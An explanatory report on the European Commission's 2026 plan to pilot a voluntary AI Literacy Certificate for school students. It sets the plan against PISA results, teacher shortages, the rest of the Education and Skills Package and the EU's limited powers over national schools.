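# The European Commission's 2026 plan for voluntary AI literacy certificates for school students

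## What did the Commission announce on 5 November 2026?

On 5 November 2026, the European Commission announced the AI Literacy Certificate for school students, which it plans to pilot from the 2027/28 school year. The Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU), which means it proposes measures and runs EU programmes. The certificate is one item in an Education and Skills Package that mostly concerns other problems, including weak reading and mathematics and a shortage of teachers. The EU's 27 member states run their own schools, so the Commission can offer them the certificate but cannot make them use it.

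AI literacy means the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. For students, those systems are mostly generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, as when a chatbot drafts an essay. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report on generative AI in education published six weeks before the announcement, contrasts it with older AI systems, which mainly sort information, recognise patterns or make predictions. The report also cites experimental studies in which students who worked constructively with generative AI learned more, while those who took its output at face value could learn less. These findings help explain why the Commission cares how students use these tools.

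### The Commission's wording

The commitment itself is one sentence long. EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) has it in English, and CDE Almería's *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas* (2026), from the EU documentation centre at the University of Almería, has it in Spanish. The two versions match so closely that both probably come from the Commission's press release. The sentence contains three promises:

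- The Commission will develop reference learning outcomes for AI literacy, suited to students' ages.
- It will develop guidance on how to assess AI literacy.
- It will pilot an AI Literacy Certificate "for learners" (in the Spanish, "alumnos", pupils) from the school year 2027/28.

Reference learning outcomes are statements of what students of a given age should know and be able to do. A hypothetical outcome for 12-year-olds is that a student can explain why a chatbot sometimes makes up a source. Countries may adopt, adapt or ignore these statements. Chronicle.lu's *European Commission Launches Education Package to Address Declining Standards* (2026) calls them "standards", which sounds more binding than the Commission intends. Assessment guidance is advice to teachers and examiners on how to check whether a student has reached an outcome.

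The outcomes and guidance will build on the AI Literacy Framework, a list of what primary and secondary students should learn about AI. The Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the framework in June 2026. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies and runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.

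The sentence ties the outcomes and the guidance to the framework but mentions the certificate separately, after a comma. The Commission has not explicitly promised that the certificate will test the outcomes, or that there will be a test at all, though it would be odd to write a set of outcomes and then certify something else. A student might earn the certificate by passing an exam, finishing a course or handing in a project. The Commission can also change or abandon the certificate after the pilot.

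The certificate, unlike some other parts of the package, also seems not to need a vote by the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) describes two proposed Council recommendations, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession, that the Council has yet to adopt. Council recommendations are not binding, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) points out. Both articles present the certificate as something the Commission will do itself. If so, the pilot does not have to wait for the ministers, but it does need willing schools, and the ministers' governments run most of those.

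### What the officials said it is for

Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for skills, gave the fullest account of the certificate's purpose. She said it would help pupils learn how AI works, check its answers, notice when someone is using it to manipulate them, and "know when to switch off", according to a story by the French news agency AFP that Naharnet published as *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026).

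Understanding how AI works is mostly knowledge, while checking an answer or spotting manipulation is a skill that a student can demonstrate on a task. Knowing when to switch off is harder to assess, because a student may give the right answer in an exam but still stay up late talking to a chatbot. Making things with AI is not on her list, though it is one of the framework's four domains.

Mînzatu also insisted that preparing students to use AI does not contradict the Commission's push for legislation to curb young teenagers' access to social media, Naharnet reported. She argued that AI can strengthen tutoring and personalised learning, and that such uses have "nothing to do with the addictive algorithms of platforms". That is a fair answer for tutoring software that a school has chosen, but less obviously so for the general chatbots that students open on their own phones, where the advice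 about switching off presumably matters most.

She had already called AI literacy "a foundational competence" in June, when the Commission and the OECD presented the framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms*.

In a statement reproduced by CDE Almería, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU was backing member states to raise standards in literacy, mathematics, science, digital education and citizenship education. She also said that well-trained teachers were essential for giving children the skills they need to deal safely with AI. The Austrian news agency APA used her remark about children and AI to explain the aim of the certificate, in a story published by News.at as *EU-Kommission plant freiwilligen KI-Führerschein für Schüler* (2026). The remark fits the certificate well enough, but she was speaking about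 the whole package and did not mention the certificate in that statement.

APA added that the Commission wants to encourage a "safe and critical" use of AI. It also gave an economic reason that neither official mentioned, which is that the EU and the OECD expect most occupations to eventually require people to handle AI safely.

### What only the press reports contain

The Commission's sentence omits several details that have shaped public discussion of the certificate, the best known being the students' age. It refers to "learners" without giving an age, but Naharnet and Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) both reported a certificate for 15-year-olds. The AFP story attributes the age to "Brussels", and Euronews is a separate newsroom, so the Commission very likely gave it to journalists that day.

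It is less clear whether 15 is a fixed age for the certificate. The reference learning outcomes will cover more than one age, and the framework starts in primary school, so 15 could be the age for the pilot only. The Commission may have chosen it to match PISA, which students sit at 15, though neither Mînzatu nor von der Leyen gave that reason in the remarks the press quoted. The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in PISA 2029, and the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists that assessment among the initiatives the framework complements.

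Euronews wrote that the certificate would go to "successful" 15-year-olds, and Loupia (2026), in *L'Union européenne prépare un certificat sur l'IA pour les élèves*, wrote of students who succeed. Both imply that a student can fail. The Commission's sentence mentions guidance on assessment, which also suggests this, but it sets no condition for getting the certificate.

The word "voluntary" comes from APA. It is almost certainly accurate for governments, because the Commission doesn't run Europe's schools and can't impose a certificate on them. The certificate could still be compulsory for some students. APA described it as something teachers can bring into their lessons, and a teacher who does so might let each student choose or might require the whole class to take it. A ministry could likewise decline the pilot, or join it and enrol every school in a region.

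APA is also the source of "KI-Führerschein" (AI driving licence), the label that German-language readers will know. The label is somewhat misleading because people may not legally drive without a driving licence. Nothing in the coverage of the announcement suggests that students without the certificate would lose access to AI, at school or anywhere else.

Some reports also give the start date as 2027/28, while others say "the next school year". Both mean the same year, because the Commission made its announcement in November 2026, during the 2026/27 school year. Euronews' *EU plant ein KI-Kompetenz-Zertifikat für 15-jährige Schüler ab 2027* (2026) uses both forms, with 2027 in the headline and the next school year in the summary.

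The reports differ on what should happen by the 2027/28 school year. According to APA, the Commission wants to design the certificate by then. According to the English Euronews story, students will receive it for that year. The Commission's own wording is the loosest. It describes a pilot "from" 2027/28, so one that began in spring 2028 would still be on time. If the pilot begins when most European schools go back in autumn 2027, the Commission has about ten months from the announcement to write the outcomes and the guidance, settle on a form of certificate and find schools to try it.

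### What nobody has yet been told

The Commission's sentence and the AFP, APA and Xinhua stories leave nearly all the practical questions unanswered. They do not specify which countries will take part, who will test the students, who will issue the certificate, where the pass mark will lie, what the certificate will cost a school or a family, what legal value it will carry, what budget the pilot has, or how anyone will evaluate the pilot. The Commission may have decided some of these points internally or set them out in more technical documents.

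The more important of these gaps are who tests students and who issues the certificate, because both affect how much the certificate is worth. If teachers assess their own students, the pilot will be cheap and easy to expand, but the standard for passing may vary between schools. Outside examiners could keep the standard consistent, at a higher cost. An employer or college may also treat a certificate from a national ministry differently from one that a school has printed from a template.

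The certificate's legal value depends on the member states, because each decides which qualifications count towards a school-leaving grade or a university place. Unless some of them choose to recognise it, the certificate will be evidence of learning that students can show to others, who will decide how much weight to give it.

EUbusiness reports that Erasmus+, the EU's education and exchange programme, will support 30 regional advisory services and new alliances between schools, but it names no fund for the certificate. There is also no obvious place to find a cost estimate, because the European Commission's *Education Package 2040 Roadmap*, which the Commission used to invite comments before it wrote the package, is labelled "without an impact assessment". An impact assessment is a study of options, costs and likely effects that the Commission prepares for its more important proposals.

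Evaluation is the most urgent gap, because by 2028 it will be too late to collect the data needed to learn whether the certificate changes anything. Someone has to measure students' skills before the pilot starts, and preferably also those of similar students who do not take part.

### Timeline

The certificate followed about a year and a half of EU work on AI in schools, most of it on the framework and on teachers.

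- 2025: The Commission and the OECD launch a draft of the framework and open consultations on it. About 1,000 people follow the online launch, according to the European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI*. Code.org, an American non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, supports the drafting.
- 11 May 2026: The Council approves conclusions on teachers and AI. Council conclusions are a non-binding statement of the ministers' common position, and these call on member states to prepare teachers both to use AI and to teach about it, as EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers* relates.
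- 18 June 2026: The Commission and the OECD present the finished framework at an event in Brussels, which Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools* describes. In its own announcement the European Commission promises an education package for later in the year.
- 30 July 2026: The Commission asks the public for evidence to help it prepare the package, with a deadline of 8 September. The European Commission's *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (2026) lists three areas for comment: basic skills, teachers and trainers, and digital education infrastructure. A certificate for students is not among them.
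- 5 November 2026: The Commission presents the Education and Skills Package and announces the certificate.
- 20 November 2026: The date that the Commission set for an education and skills summit to start putting the package into practice, according to Xinhua.
- School year 2027/28: The pilot of the AI Literacy Certificate begins, if the Commission keeps to its plan.

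## What is the rest of the Education and Skills Package meant to fix?

Most of the Education and Skills Package deals with weak basic skills and a shortage of teachers, problems that schools had before chatbots. About a third of 15-year-olds in the EU fall short of the minimum level in mathematics, nearly as many fall short in reading, and schools in many countries cannot find enough teachers. The package includes a proposed Council recommendation on each problem, along with EU-funded projects for schools and a strategy for vocational training. Both problems also matter for the certificate, because students who read poorly will struggle to check what a chatbot writes, and schools need teachers with time to teach AI literacy.

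### Students below the minimum

The Commission's case begins with PISA 2025. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the test, and that the average scores of OECD countries were the lowest on record in reading, mathematics and science. The EU figures for 2025 come from The Brussels Times. Those for 2022 come from two Agence Europe bulletins, *Results of 2022 PISA study confront EU with twin challenge of equity* for reading and science, and *‘Education and Training Monitor 2024’, learning about sustainability and basic skills* for mathematics.

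| Subject | Underachievers in 2022 | Underachievers in 2025 | Change in percentage points | Top performers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.5% | 33.9% | +4.4 | 6.8% |
| Reading | 26.2% | 31.3% | +5.1 | 4.8% |
| Science | 24.2% | 25.9% | +1.7 | 6.4% |

All three shares of underachievers rose between the 2022 and 2025 tests, and the share of top performers fell, as Xinhua noted. Some recovery would not have been surprising, since the 2022 test came soon after the pandemic school closures.

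The EU wants fewer than 15% of students to underachieve in each subject by 2030, as 张 and 张 reported in *欧盟推出一揽子方案应对教育挑战* (2026), a story for Xinhua's Chinese service. The shares underachieving in mathematics and reading would have to fall by more than half. Only one more round of PISA, in 2029, will take place before then, and the students who will sit it are already 12 or 13. The EU set the same target for 2020 and missed it in all three subjects.

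Governments have nevertheless kept the number. ETUCE's *Future of Funding* (2026) describes a revision of the EU's 2030 education targets that raised the ambition on early school leaving and higher education but left the target for basic skills as it was. (ETUCE is the European Trade Union Committee for Education, the federation of teachers' unions.)

Mînzatu summed up the results by saying that one in three 15-year-olds "struggles with reading and mathematics", according to EUbusiness. That is about right for each subject separately, but the share who underachieve in both must be smaller, since some students are weak in only one.

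An underachiever is a student below level 2 on the PISA scale, which is a modest standard. The OECD's standard examples of level 2 mathematics are comparing the length of two routes and converting a price into another currency. In a made-up task of this kind, a student might have to find the shorter of two routes to a town, one of 4 km and then 7 km, the other of 5 km and then 5.5 km. Many students below level 2 could do both additions if told to, but they can't reliably work out for themselves that they need to add up each route and compare the totals. In reading, a student at level 2 can find the main idea in a text of moderate length.

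Top performers are students at level 5 or 6. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026), an overview of the results, describes them as able to critique methods and evidence, handle complex information and justify decisions in unfamiliar situations. These are close to the skills that Mînzatu wants students to apply to AI. Only about one EU student in 15 performs at that level in mathematics or science, and one in 20 in reading. If the Commission wants most 15-year-olds to pass, the certificate will probably have to use easier tasks, such as checking one date in a chatbot's answer against an encyclopedia.

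### Wide differences behind the average

A single EU figure doesn't show how widely results differ between member states. Estonia came first in Europe in science and sixth among all participants, according to the *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026). Slovakia was one of the few OECD countries to improve in science. By contrast, Politis' *EU Flags Weak Basic Skills Among Cypriot Students* reported that the share of low performers in mathematics in Cyprus had already risen from 36.9% in 2018 to 53.2% in 2022. A recommendation addressed to all member states has to be useful in both Estonia and Cyprus, which helps explain why its demands are so general.

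Differences within countries are just as large. Across the EU, 48% of the poorest students missed the minimum in mathematics in 2022, against 29.5% of all students, according to Politis. In every subject, the gap between strong and weak students has since become the widest that PISA has recorded, according to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*. In science, it grew by more than 15 points between 2018 and 2025 on average across OECD countries. The best students' science scores have hardly changed over the long run, while weaker students often do worse than their counterparts did 20 years ago.

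If schools with strong students are the first to sign up for the voluntary certificate, it will mostly go to teenagers who would have coped with AI anyway.

The causes of the fall in results are much less certain than the fall itself. PISA tests each group of students only once, so it can show a correlation between scores and poverty, for example, but cannot easily separate one cause from another. *The twin challenge of equity and excellence in basic skills*, the Commission's analysis of the 2022 round, found that underachievement rose in most countries between 2018 and 2022, which makes a purely national explanation unlikely. In a study for the Commission, *Mapping evidence of decline in basic skills and potential contributing factors*, Sankalaite (2025) concluded that years of reform centred on inclusion and digitalisation had not improved core academic results. She suspected a mismatch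 between the aims of the reforms and what students learn. This does not prove that the reforms failed, since results might have been worse without them, but it is a reason for caution about another digital initiative.

### The recommendation on basic skills

The EU counts five basic skills: reading, mathematics, science, digital skills and citizenship. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)88* (2025) includes media literacy and crisis preparedness in citizenship. AI literacy overlaps with digital skills and citizenship but is not a separate basic skill.

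In the first proposed recommendation, the Commission asks member states to do four things:

- aim reforms and investment at raising achievement in basic skills;
- give schools and teachers the autonomy to act;
- make more use of teaching methods that have evidence behind them;
- improve the support that individual schools receive.

Little in this list is objectionable, but it is hard to tell what a ministry would do differently as a result. The European Commission was more concrete in July, when its call for evidence gave examples of "basic skills acceleration measures": tutoring, evidence-based teaching, teacher education and digital tools. Tutoring is the most promising of these. Randomised trials, many of them American, have found that regular tutoring in small groups raises scores in reading and mathematics, although large programmes tend to achieve less than small ones. Tutoring also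 needs staff, who are hard to find when teachers are in short supply.

The Council has already adopted two similar recommendations. Pathways to School Success, adopted in 2022, also aimed to reduce underachievement. Another, adopted in March 2026, covered skills in the workforce. The Council of the European Union's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026) introduces its draft, which listed stronger basic skills and vocational training among its aims. Students who took PISA in 2025 had little time to benefit from the first recommendation and none to benefit from the second, so the new results can't be used to judge either. The Commission is therefore proposing its third recommendation on the subject in about four years without knowing how well the first one worked.

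The EU itself is mainly adding European School Alliances. Each will bring schools and school authorities from several member states into a long-term partnership to improve students' results in at least one basic skill, and each must have a measurable improvement plan. Erasmus+ will start paying for them in 2027, and the Commission hopes to reach 100 alliances a year under the EU's 2028–2034 long-term budget. Digital skills count as a basic skill, so an alliance could presumably work on AI literacy, though nobody has announced one that will. The EU will also connect and fund advisory services for schools.

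If the Commission reaches 100 new alliances in each of the seven years, and each alliance has ten schools with 500 students, the alliances would cover 3.5 million students. If a third of those students are below the minimum, the alliances would reach about 1.2 million underachievers, while the European Commission (2025) has put the number of underachieving pupils in Europe at 18 million. The size of an alliance here is a guess, and a few large cities could change the total. But the alliances are too few to bring the EU average down directly. They would have to find methods that other schools copy, which is what the Commission said in July it expects.

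Whether they find any depends on the improvement plans. A school that joins after a bad year will often do better the next year whatever it does, and schools that volunteer tend to have energetic heads. An alliance that only compares its own results before and after can easily mistake either effect for success, so it would also need to follow similar schools outside the alliance. Member countries also set different national tests, so the partners would need a common test or have to settle for separate measures.

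### Too few teachers

Countries count teaching vacancies differently, so comparisons often rely on what school heads tell PISA. In the 2022 round, 73% of students in Germany attended a school whose head said a lack of teaching staff was holding back instruction. The OECD's country notes give shares of 67% in France and 62% in Portugal. France's share was only 17% in 2018. The 2025 round suggests that shortages remain normal. ETUCE's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that only 28.8% of students in OECD countries attend schools with no reported shortage.

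These answers are only a rough measure of shortages and do not show how many teachers Europe needs. A head who lacks one physics teacher may give the same answer as a head who lacks a dozen teachers, and a jump like the French one may partly reflect how worried heads felt that year. The reported rise is still plausible, and the Commission adds that the gaps are worst in science and technology subjects, in vocational schools and in disadvantaged regions.

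The teacher shortage is partly due to an ageing workforce. According to the July call for evidence, 40% of Europe's teachers are 50 or older, so most of that group will retire within about 15 years. Too few students in some countries enter or finish teacher training to replace them, and many new teachers leave early.

Pay is probably another cause. According to ETUCE's *New European Commission report confirms* (2026), the Commission found in its September 2026 report, *Investing in Education 2026*, that lower secondary teachers start on 58% of what similarly educated workers earn and reach 89% at the top of the scale. The first figure overstates the gap if the comparison includes workers of all ages, as such comparisons usually do, because beginners in any profession earn less than older colleagues. The second is stronger evidence, since it shows that even the best-paid classroom teachers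 earn less than similarly educated workers. The Commission also cited research on whether pay changes who teaches. In one study, Nagler, Piopiunik and West compared teachers in Florida and found that those who had started during a recession were better at raising test scores, presumably because talented graduates had fewer well-paid alternatives. That is better evidence than a survey of opinions, though it comes from one American state.

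Money is only part of the explanation, since the Commission's report also found that stress substantially lowers teachers' willingness to stay. In TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers, 76.5% said in 2024 that they would choose the profession again, down from 79.2% in 2018, with a sharper drop among experienced teachers. Almost half of lower secondary teachers in Europe experience work-related stress, and 24% say that the job harms their mental health, according to figures from the EU's workplace safety agency publicised by ETUCE (2026). Paperwork is among the main sources of stress. The Commission says that teachers spend only half their working time teaching and about a quarter preparing lessons and marking. The rest goes to colleagues, parents, management, administration and their own training. Teachers would have to fit a new certificate, with its own guidance and assessment, into the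 same working week.

### The EU Teachers Agenda

The second proposed recommendation, the EU Teachers Agenda, responds fairly directly to this diagnosis. The Commission asks member states to offer teachers attractive careers and working conditions, strengthen their initial training and professional development, and give them "agency in the use of AI", meaning a say in whether and how AI is used in their lessons. It also encourages governments to invite teachers' representatives to the High-Level Group on Education and Training, where senior national officials discuss EU education policy.

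The package does not fund teachers' salaries, which are paid by EU governments, and higher pay is the most expensive of the recommended measures. EU countries spent 4.8% of GDP on education in 2024, according to the Commission's September report, and education's share of public spending remains below its pre-pandemic level. A government that wants to follow the recommendation will have to fund raises from its own budget or start with cheaper measures such as cutting paperwork.

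The EU's own contribution is a second generation of Teacher Academies. The existing academies are partnerships of teacher-training institutions and schools from several countries, funded by Erasmus+. From 2027, "Teacher Academies 2.0" will focus on novice teachers and school leaders. Focusing on novices makes sense because many leave in their first years. It helps less with AI, because the 40% of teachers who are 50 or older will also be teaching AI literacy in 2027, and they finished their initial training long ago.

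### Vocational training

The vocational strategy is the part of the package most directly about jobs. Gaveas (2026) wrote in *Κομισιόν*, a report for HuffPost Greece, that the Commission wants vocational education to be a first choice for young people rather than a fallback for those who do not go to university. He noted that the strategy emphasizes occupations that need practical skills and physical presence, which AI is less likely to take over soon. Xinhua lists energy, manufacturing, healthcare and construction among the sectors.

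The strategy has three main projects. A European Sectoral Training Accelerator will pilot short training modules from 2027, which vocational schools can add to their national programmes. From 2028, companies and vocational schools will set up joint training centres. An online marketplace will help apprentices find training abroad. In some countries, fifteen-year-olds are already in vocational schools or about to enter them, so a certificate designed only for general schools would miss many students that age.

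### From plan to package

The package goes back to March 2025, when the Commission launched an Action Plan on Basic Skills and the Union of Skills, its strategy for education and training at all ages. Those plans already included several of the November 2026 measures. The Commission promised to pilot the first School Alliances in 2026, and *The Union of Skills must ensure equal opportunities for all*, a response from the European disability services association EASPD, lists an EU Teachers and Trainers Agenda among the commitments.

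The action plan's main measure was a Basic Skills Support Scheme, meant to identify students' difficulties earlier and respond faster. In March 2026, the European Union's strategy brochure, *Union of skills* (2026), still listed a "dedicated support scheme" as part of the coming education package. Neither The Brussels Times nor Xinhua mentions a scheme of that name in its account of the package the Commission presented. The alliances and advisory services may have absorbed it. If so, the emphasis has moved from helping struggling students directly to helping schools learn from one another, which is cheaper for the EU but takes longer to help children who cannot read.

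Other changes are smaller:

- Dedicated funding for the alliances starts in 2027. The action plan had promised a pilot in 2026, so this is either a delay or simply the step after the pilot.
- The brochure listed the vocational strategy separately from the education package. It became the package's fourth part, and the word "Skills" joined the title.
- The brochure promised a digital education roadmap to 2030, while the July call for evidence spoke of a roadmap for the whole of education to 2040.
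- In July the Commission intended to spread AI literacy through "capacity building and practical resources". By November it had added the certificate.

The Commission did not mention the certificate in its call for evidence, so it did not use the call to ask teachers and exam boards at what age students should receive it or who should assess them. Both groups are well placed to answer these questions.

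### Reactions and the November summit

Teachers' unions had lobbied for the package for months, and they got part of what they wanted. In September, ETUCE asked the Commission to put the teaching profession at the centre of it. In October, ETUCE's director, Jelmer Evers, linked school protests in France to underinvestment and teacher shortages across Europe, according to ETUCE's *CNN Interview* (2026). The Teachers Agenda became one of the two proposed recommendations, and the invitation to the High-Level Group responds to a long-standing complaint that teachers have too little influence on policy. Only 18% of teachers in the EU feel they can influence education policy in their country.

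The unions' response after 5 November was friendly but guarded. At a seminar in the European Parliament on 18 November, Mînzatu called the Teachers Agenda a key pillar of the package, ETUCE (2026) reported. Evers asked for investment in schools and for teachers to help govern the EU's new AI projects in education, and he warned against loosening digital protections. In September, before the certificate was announced, ETUCE had argued in writing about the response to PISA that more testing would not bring lasting improvement. It would probably raise the same objection if the certificate turns out to be an exam.

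Education ministers met in Brussels the next day and adopted two sets of conclusions, one on science and technology education and one on the competences people need to deal with AI, according to Ministerul Educației și Cercetării's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a statement by the Romanian education ministry. In the first, ministers named the lack of qualified science and technology teachers as a common problem. In the second, they listed overreliance and harm to cognitive abilities among the risks of AI, and asked that teaching remain centred on people. The conclusions suggest that ministers share the Commission's diagnosis, though they don't judge the package itself, because the Irish presidency of the Council had negotiated them separately. Romania's minister, Valentin-Sorin Costreie, warned that AI could weaken human thinking and called for schools to rethink how they teach.

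The Commission planned the European Education and Skills Summit for the day after the ministers' meeting, with member states, educators and businesses taking part. Such a summit can produce promises and partnerships, but the two recommendations still need the Council's approval, and the ministers had voted only on other texts.

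## What can the EU do about schools when member states run them?

The EU can publish guidance for schools, fund school projects and recommend policies to governments, but it cannot decide what schools teach. The AI Literacy Certificate therefore depends on the authorities that run schools, which are 16 state ministries in Germany and mostly one national ministry in France.

### What the treaty allows

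The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, limits what the EU can do about schools. Under Article 6 (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016), the EU may "support, coordinate or supplement" national action in seven areas, including education, tourism and civil protection. In these areas, binding EU laws may not harmonise national ones, that is, replace 27 sets of national rules with a common set.

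Article 165 applies this to schools. It leaves member states responsible for the content of teaching and the organisation of their education systems. *Education, Vocational training and Youth*, a guide from the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians, describes this responsibility as "full". The article gives the EU two tools. The European Parliament and the Council can adopt "incentive measures", which in practice are mostly spending programmes such as Erasmus+. The Council can also adopt recommendations proposed by the Commission.

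The treaty wording for vocational schools is slightly different, partly because the EU has been involved in vocational training for longer. The European Parliament's *Education and vocational training* traces EU action on vocational training to 1957, while education in general entered the treaties only in 1992. Article 166 lets the EU have its own vocational training policy. But member states still control the content and organisation of vocational training, so the Commission could not impose the certificate on vocational schools either.

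The EU could not, for example, pass a law requiring schools to give every 15-year-old 20 hours of lessons on chatbots, but it could pay schools in ten member states to try such lessons, publish the materials and recommend them to the other 17.

The Commission can propose some laws on education, but not one that rewrites a curriculum or makes an exam compulsory. For example, it proposed the EU regulation, a binding law, on which Erasmus+ is based. The APA story on News.at therefore overstates the limit when it says the Commission cannot propose education laws at all. Schools also have to obey EU laws based on other parts of the treaty, such as the data protection rules that cover their students' records.

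### The instruments and their force

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Council recommendation | The Council, on a Commission proposal | Nobody |
| Council conclusions or resolution | The Council | Nobody |
| Erasmus+ grant | Parliament and the Council create the programme; the Commission and national agencies award the grants | Only those who accept a grant, under its terms |
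| Shared EU target | Usually the Council | No single country |
| Guidance | The Commission | Nobody |
| Pilot | The Commission and the ministries or schools that join | Only the participants, on the terms they accept |

The Council of the EU's *Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2026) contains the education targets for 2030. It states that member states should reach them "collectively" and that they are not concrete targets for individual countries. Cyprus, for example, breaks no rule if half its students stay below the minimum in mathematics. One target for digital skills is that fewer than 15% of eighth-graders should be low achievers in computer and information literacy. There is no target for AI literacy, so a government that ignores the certificate will not miss an EU target by doing so.

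The package also includes a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium for education, a legal body through which several member states can build or buy digital services together. It will deploy AI tools for schools and let education institutions exchange data securely, EUbusiness reports. The Commission sets it up by decision, but governments choose whether to join. The consortium might eventually supply software for the certificate, though the Commission has announced no such link.

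In its July call for evidence, the European Commission wrote that the package would place no binding commitments on member states and that its impact would depend on what they did. The Commission gave the same reason for not carrying out an impact assessment.

### Does the certificate need the Council's approval?

For the certificate, the Commission can write reference learning outcomes and assessment guidance on its own authority, as it did with the AI Literacy Framework. It can also run a pilot with any ministry or school that agrees to take part.

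The Council may still become involved through the budget. The current Erasmus+ programme ends in December 2027, a few months into the school year in which the pilot is due to start. If the Commission wants to pay for the pilot from Erasmus+, it may need money from both the current programme and its successor, which Parliament and the Council have to adopt. In May 2026 the Council agreed a partial negotiating position on the successor. The Council wants to give governments more control over how the programme runs, including through a committee of national representatives. Governments could use that committee to question spending on the certificate.

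The Commission might also return to the Council later if it wants every country to recognise the certificate. It would most naturally seek a recommendation, which would still leave each country free to refuse.

### What ministers have agreed about AI

The Council of the EU adopted two sets of conclusions on AI in education in 2026. The first, on 11 May, concerned teachers. The Council's press release *AI in education* (2026) presents this as the first discussion of AI and teaching in EU education policy. Every national delegation had accepted the text by April, according to the Council's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

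In the draft, ministers invite member states to include AI literacy in teacher training, offer fair access to AI tools and consider AI's effects on teachers' workload and assessment. They also invite the Commission to finish the AI Literacy Framework with the OECD and to involve teachers in designing and evaluating EU projects on AI. The last request matters for the certificate because the Commission left the certificate out of the July consultation. The Commission could still involve teachers through the pilot.

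The second set, on 19 November, came two weeks after the Commission announced the certificate. Ministers asked member states to use existing EU frameworks when developing or updating curricula, learning programmes and assessment methods, according to EUbusiness' *EU calls on states to equip citizens for the age of AI* (2026). They also asked the Commission to develop AI literacy frameworks for education beyond secondary school, as The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026) reports. Neither article mentions the certificate.

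The ministers clearly support teaching AI literacy, and the line on curricula and assessment is the closest they have come to endorsing the Commission's plan, but it does not commit them to joining the pilot. A minister can vote for such a text without changing anything at home, and most of the verbs in the May draft are as mild as "encourage", "explore" and "promote".

The ministers also sought to protect their own powers in the May draft by asking the Commission to act with "due regard for the principle of subsidiarity", the rule that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. They specified that participation in the Learning Lab, a Commission service that helps governments evaluate education policy, must remain voluntary. Governments that insist on this for such a service are unlikely to accept pressure over a certificate for students.

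### How the certificate could reach a classroom in Cologne

Cologne is in North Rhine-Westphalia, the largest German state, with more than a fifth of the country's population. The federal government can help pay for computers in its schools but cannot decide what they teach. For a 15-year-old there to receive the certificate, the following would have to happen:

1. The Commission publishes the outcomes, the assessment guidance and the terms of the pilot. If it finishes in summer 2027, schools will already have planned the coming year, and the pilot could slip.
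2. The 16 state education ministers discuss it in their standing conference, the Kultusministerkonferenz (KMK). They may agree on a common approach, but the KMK cannot make school law, and finding agreement among 16 governments takes time. A state that is keen can skip this step.
3. The state ministry in Düsseldorf decides whether to take part. Its officials compare the outcomes with the state's own curricula and choose where the lessons fit, perhaps in computer science or in a project week. The ministry can decline. The state also elects a new parliament in spring 2027, so the minister who agrees may not be the one who has to carry it out.
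4. The school signs up, unless the ministry has made participation compulsory. A head with no teacher to spare will probably say no.
5. A teacher gives the lessons and someone assesses the students. If the certificate is optional for students too, the 15-year-old can still turn it down.

The EU can also work with schools without going through their ministry, because schools can apply for Erasmus+ grants. In Germany, an office within the KMK's secretariat handles these applications. Erasmus+ has €5.3 billion for 2027, according to EUbusiness, though this must also cover exchanges and other projects. If the Commission opens the pilot to individual schools, a school in Cologne could take part even if its state does not, and its students would then have a certificate that their own ministry had not endorsed.

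### How France differs

In France, the national education ministry sets the curriculum and sends instructions through regional education authorities, each headed by a government-appointed rector. The minister could therefore bring the certificate to nearly every public secondary school in the country. If the minister refused, almost none would offer it, though some could still join through an Erasmus+ project.

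The French ministry already certifies students' digital skills on a national platform, Pix, and may prefer to add AI tasks there. The Commission could accept this if the tasks covered the Commission's learning outcomes, and France might then issue the European certificate with little extra work. If the Commission insists on a separate test, a French minister will have a good reason to stay out of the scheme.

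French politics is another risk. France had seven education ministers between May 2022 and the end of 2025, and it elects a president in April 2027, five months before the pilot could begin. A promise from the current minister may not last until then. The risk is smaller in Germany, where a new education minister can withdraw only one state.

The certificate is likely to spread unevenly in Germany, whereas France could adopt it nearly everywhere at once or not at all. Uneven adoption is less fair to students but more useful for testing whether the certificate works. If North Rhine-Westphalia joins and neighbouring Lower Saxony does not, researchers can compare similar students on either side of the border.

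### Do non-binding texts change schools?

Some member states have used voluntary EU frameworks in their own school policies. The closest precedent for the certificates' learning outcomes is DigComp, a list of digital skills that the Commission's research centre first published in 2013. No government had to use it, but the German state ministers drew on it in 2016 when they wrote a joint strategy for digital education. They committed their states to teaching the resulting list of skills to students who entered primary or lower secondary school from 2018/19 onwards.

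In an older example, the French government defined a common core of knowledge and skills for compulsory schooling in 2006 and cited the EU's draft recommendation on key competences as one of its sources. Both governments were already planning a reform and found a European list useful. The Commission's outcomes on AI literacy could help a ministry that is already planning a reform, but they will probably do little for one that has no interest in the subject.

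However, a new curriculum does not guarantee that students learn more. In ICILS, an international test of eighth-graders' computer and information literacy, about 41% of German students had only rudimentary skills in 2023, up from 33% in 2018. Most students in the 2023 test had entered lower secondary school after the states' commitment took effect. These figures show little sign that the strategy worked, although the pandemic interrupted the students' schooling and they might have done worse without the strategy.

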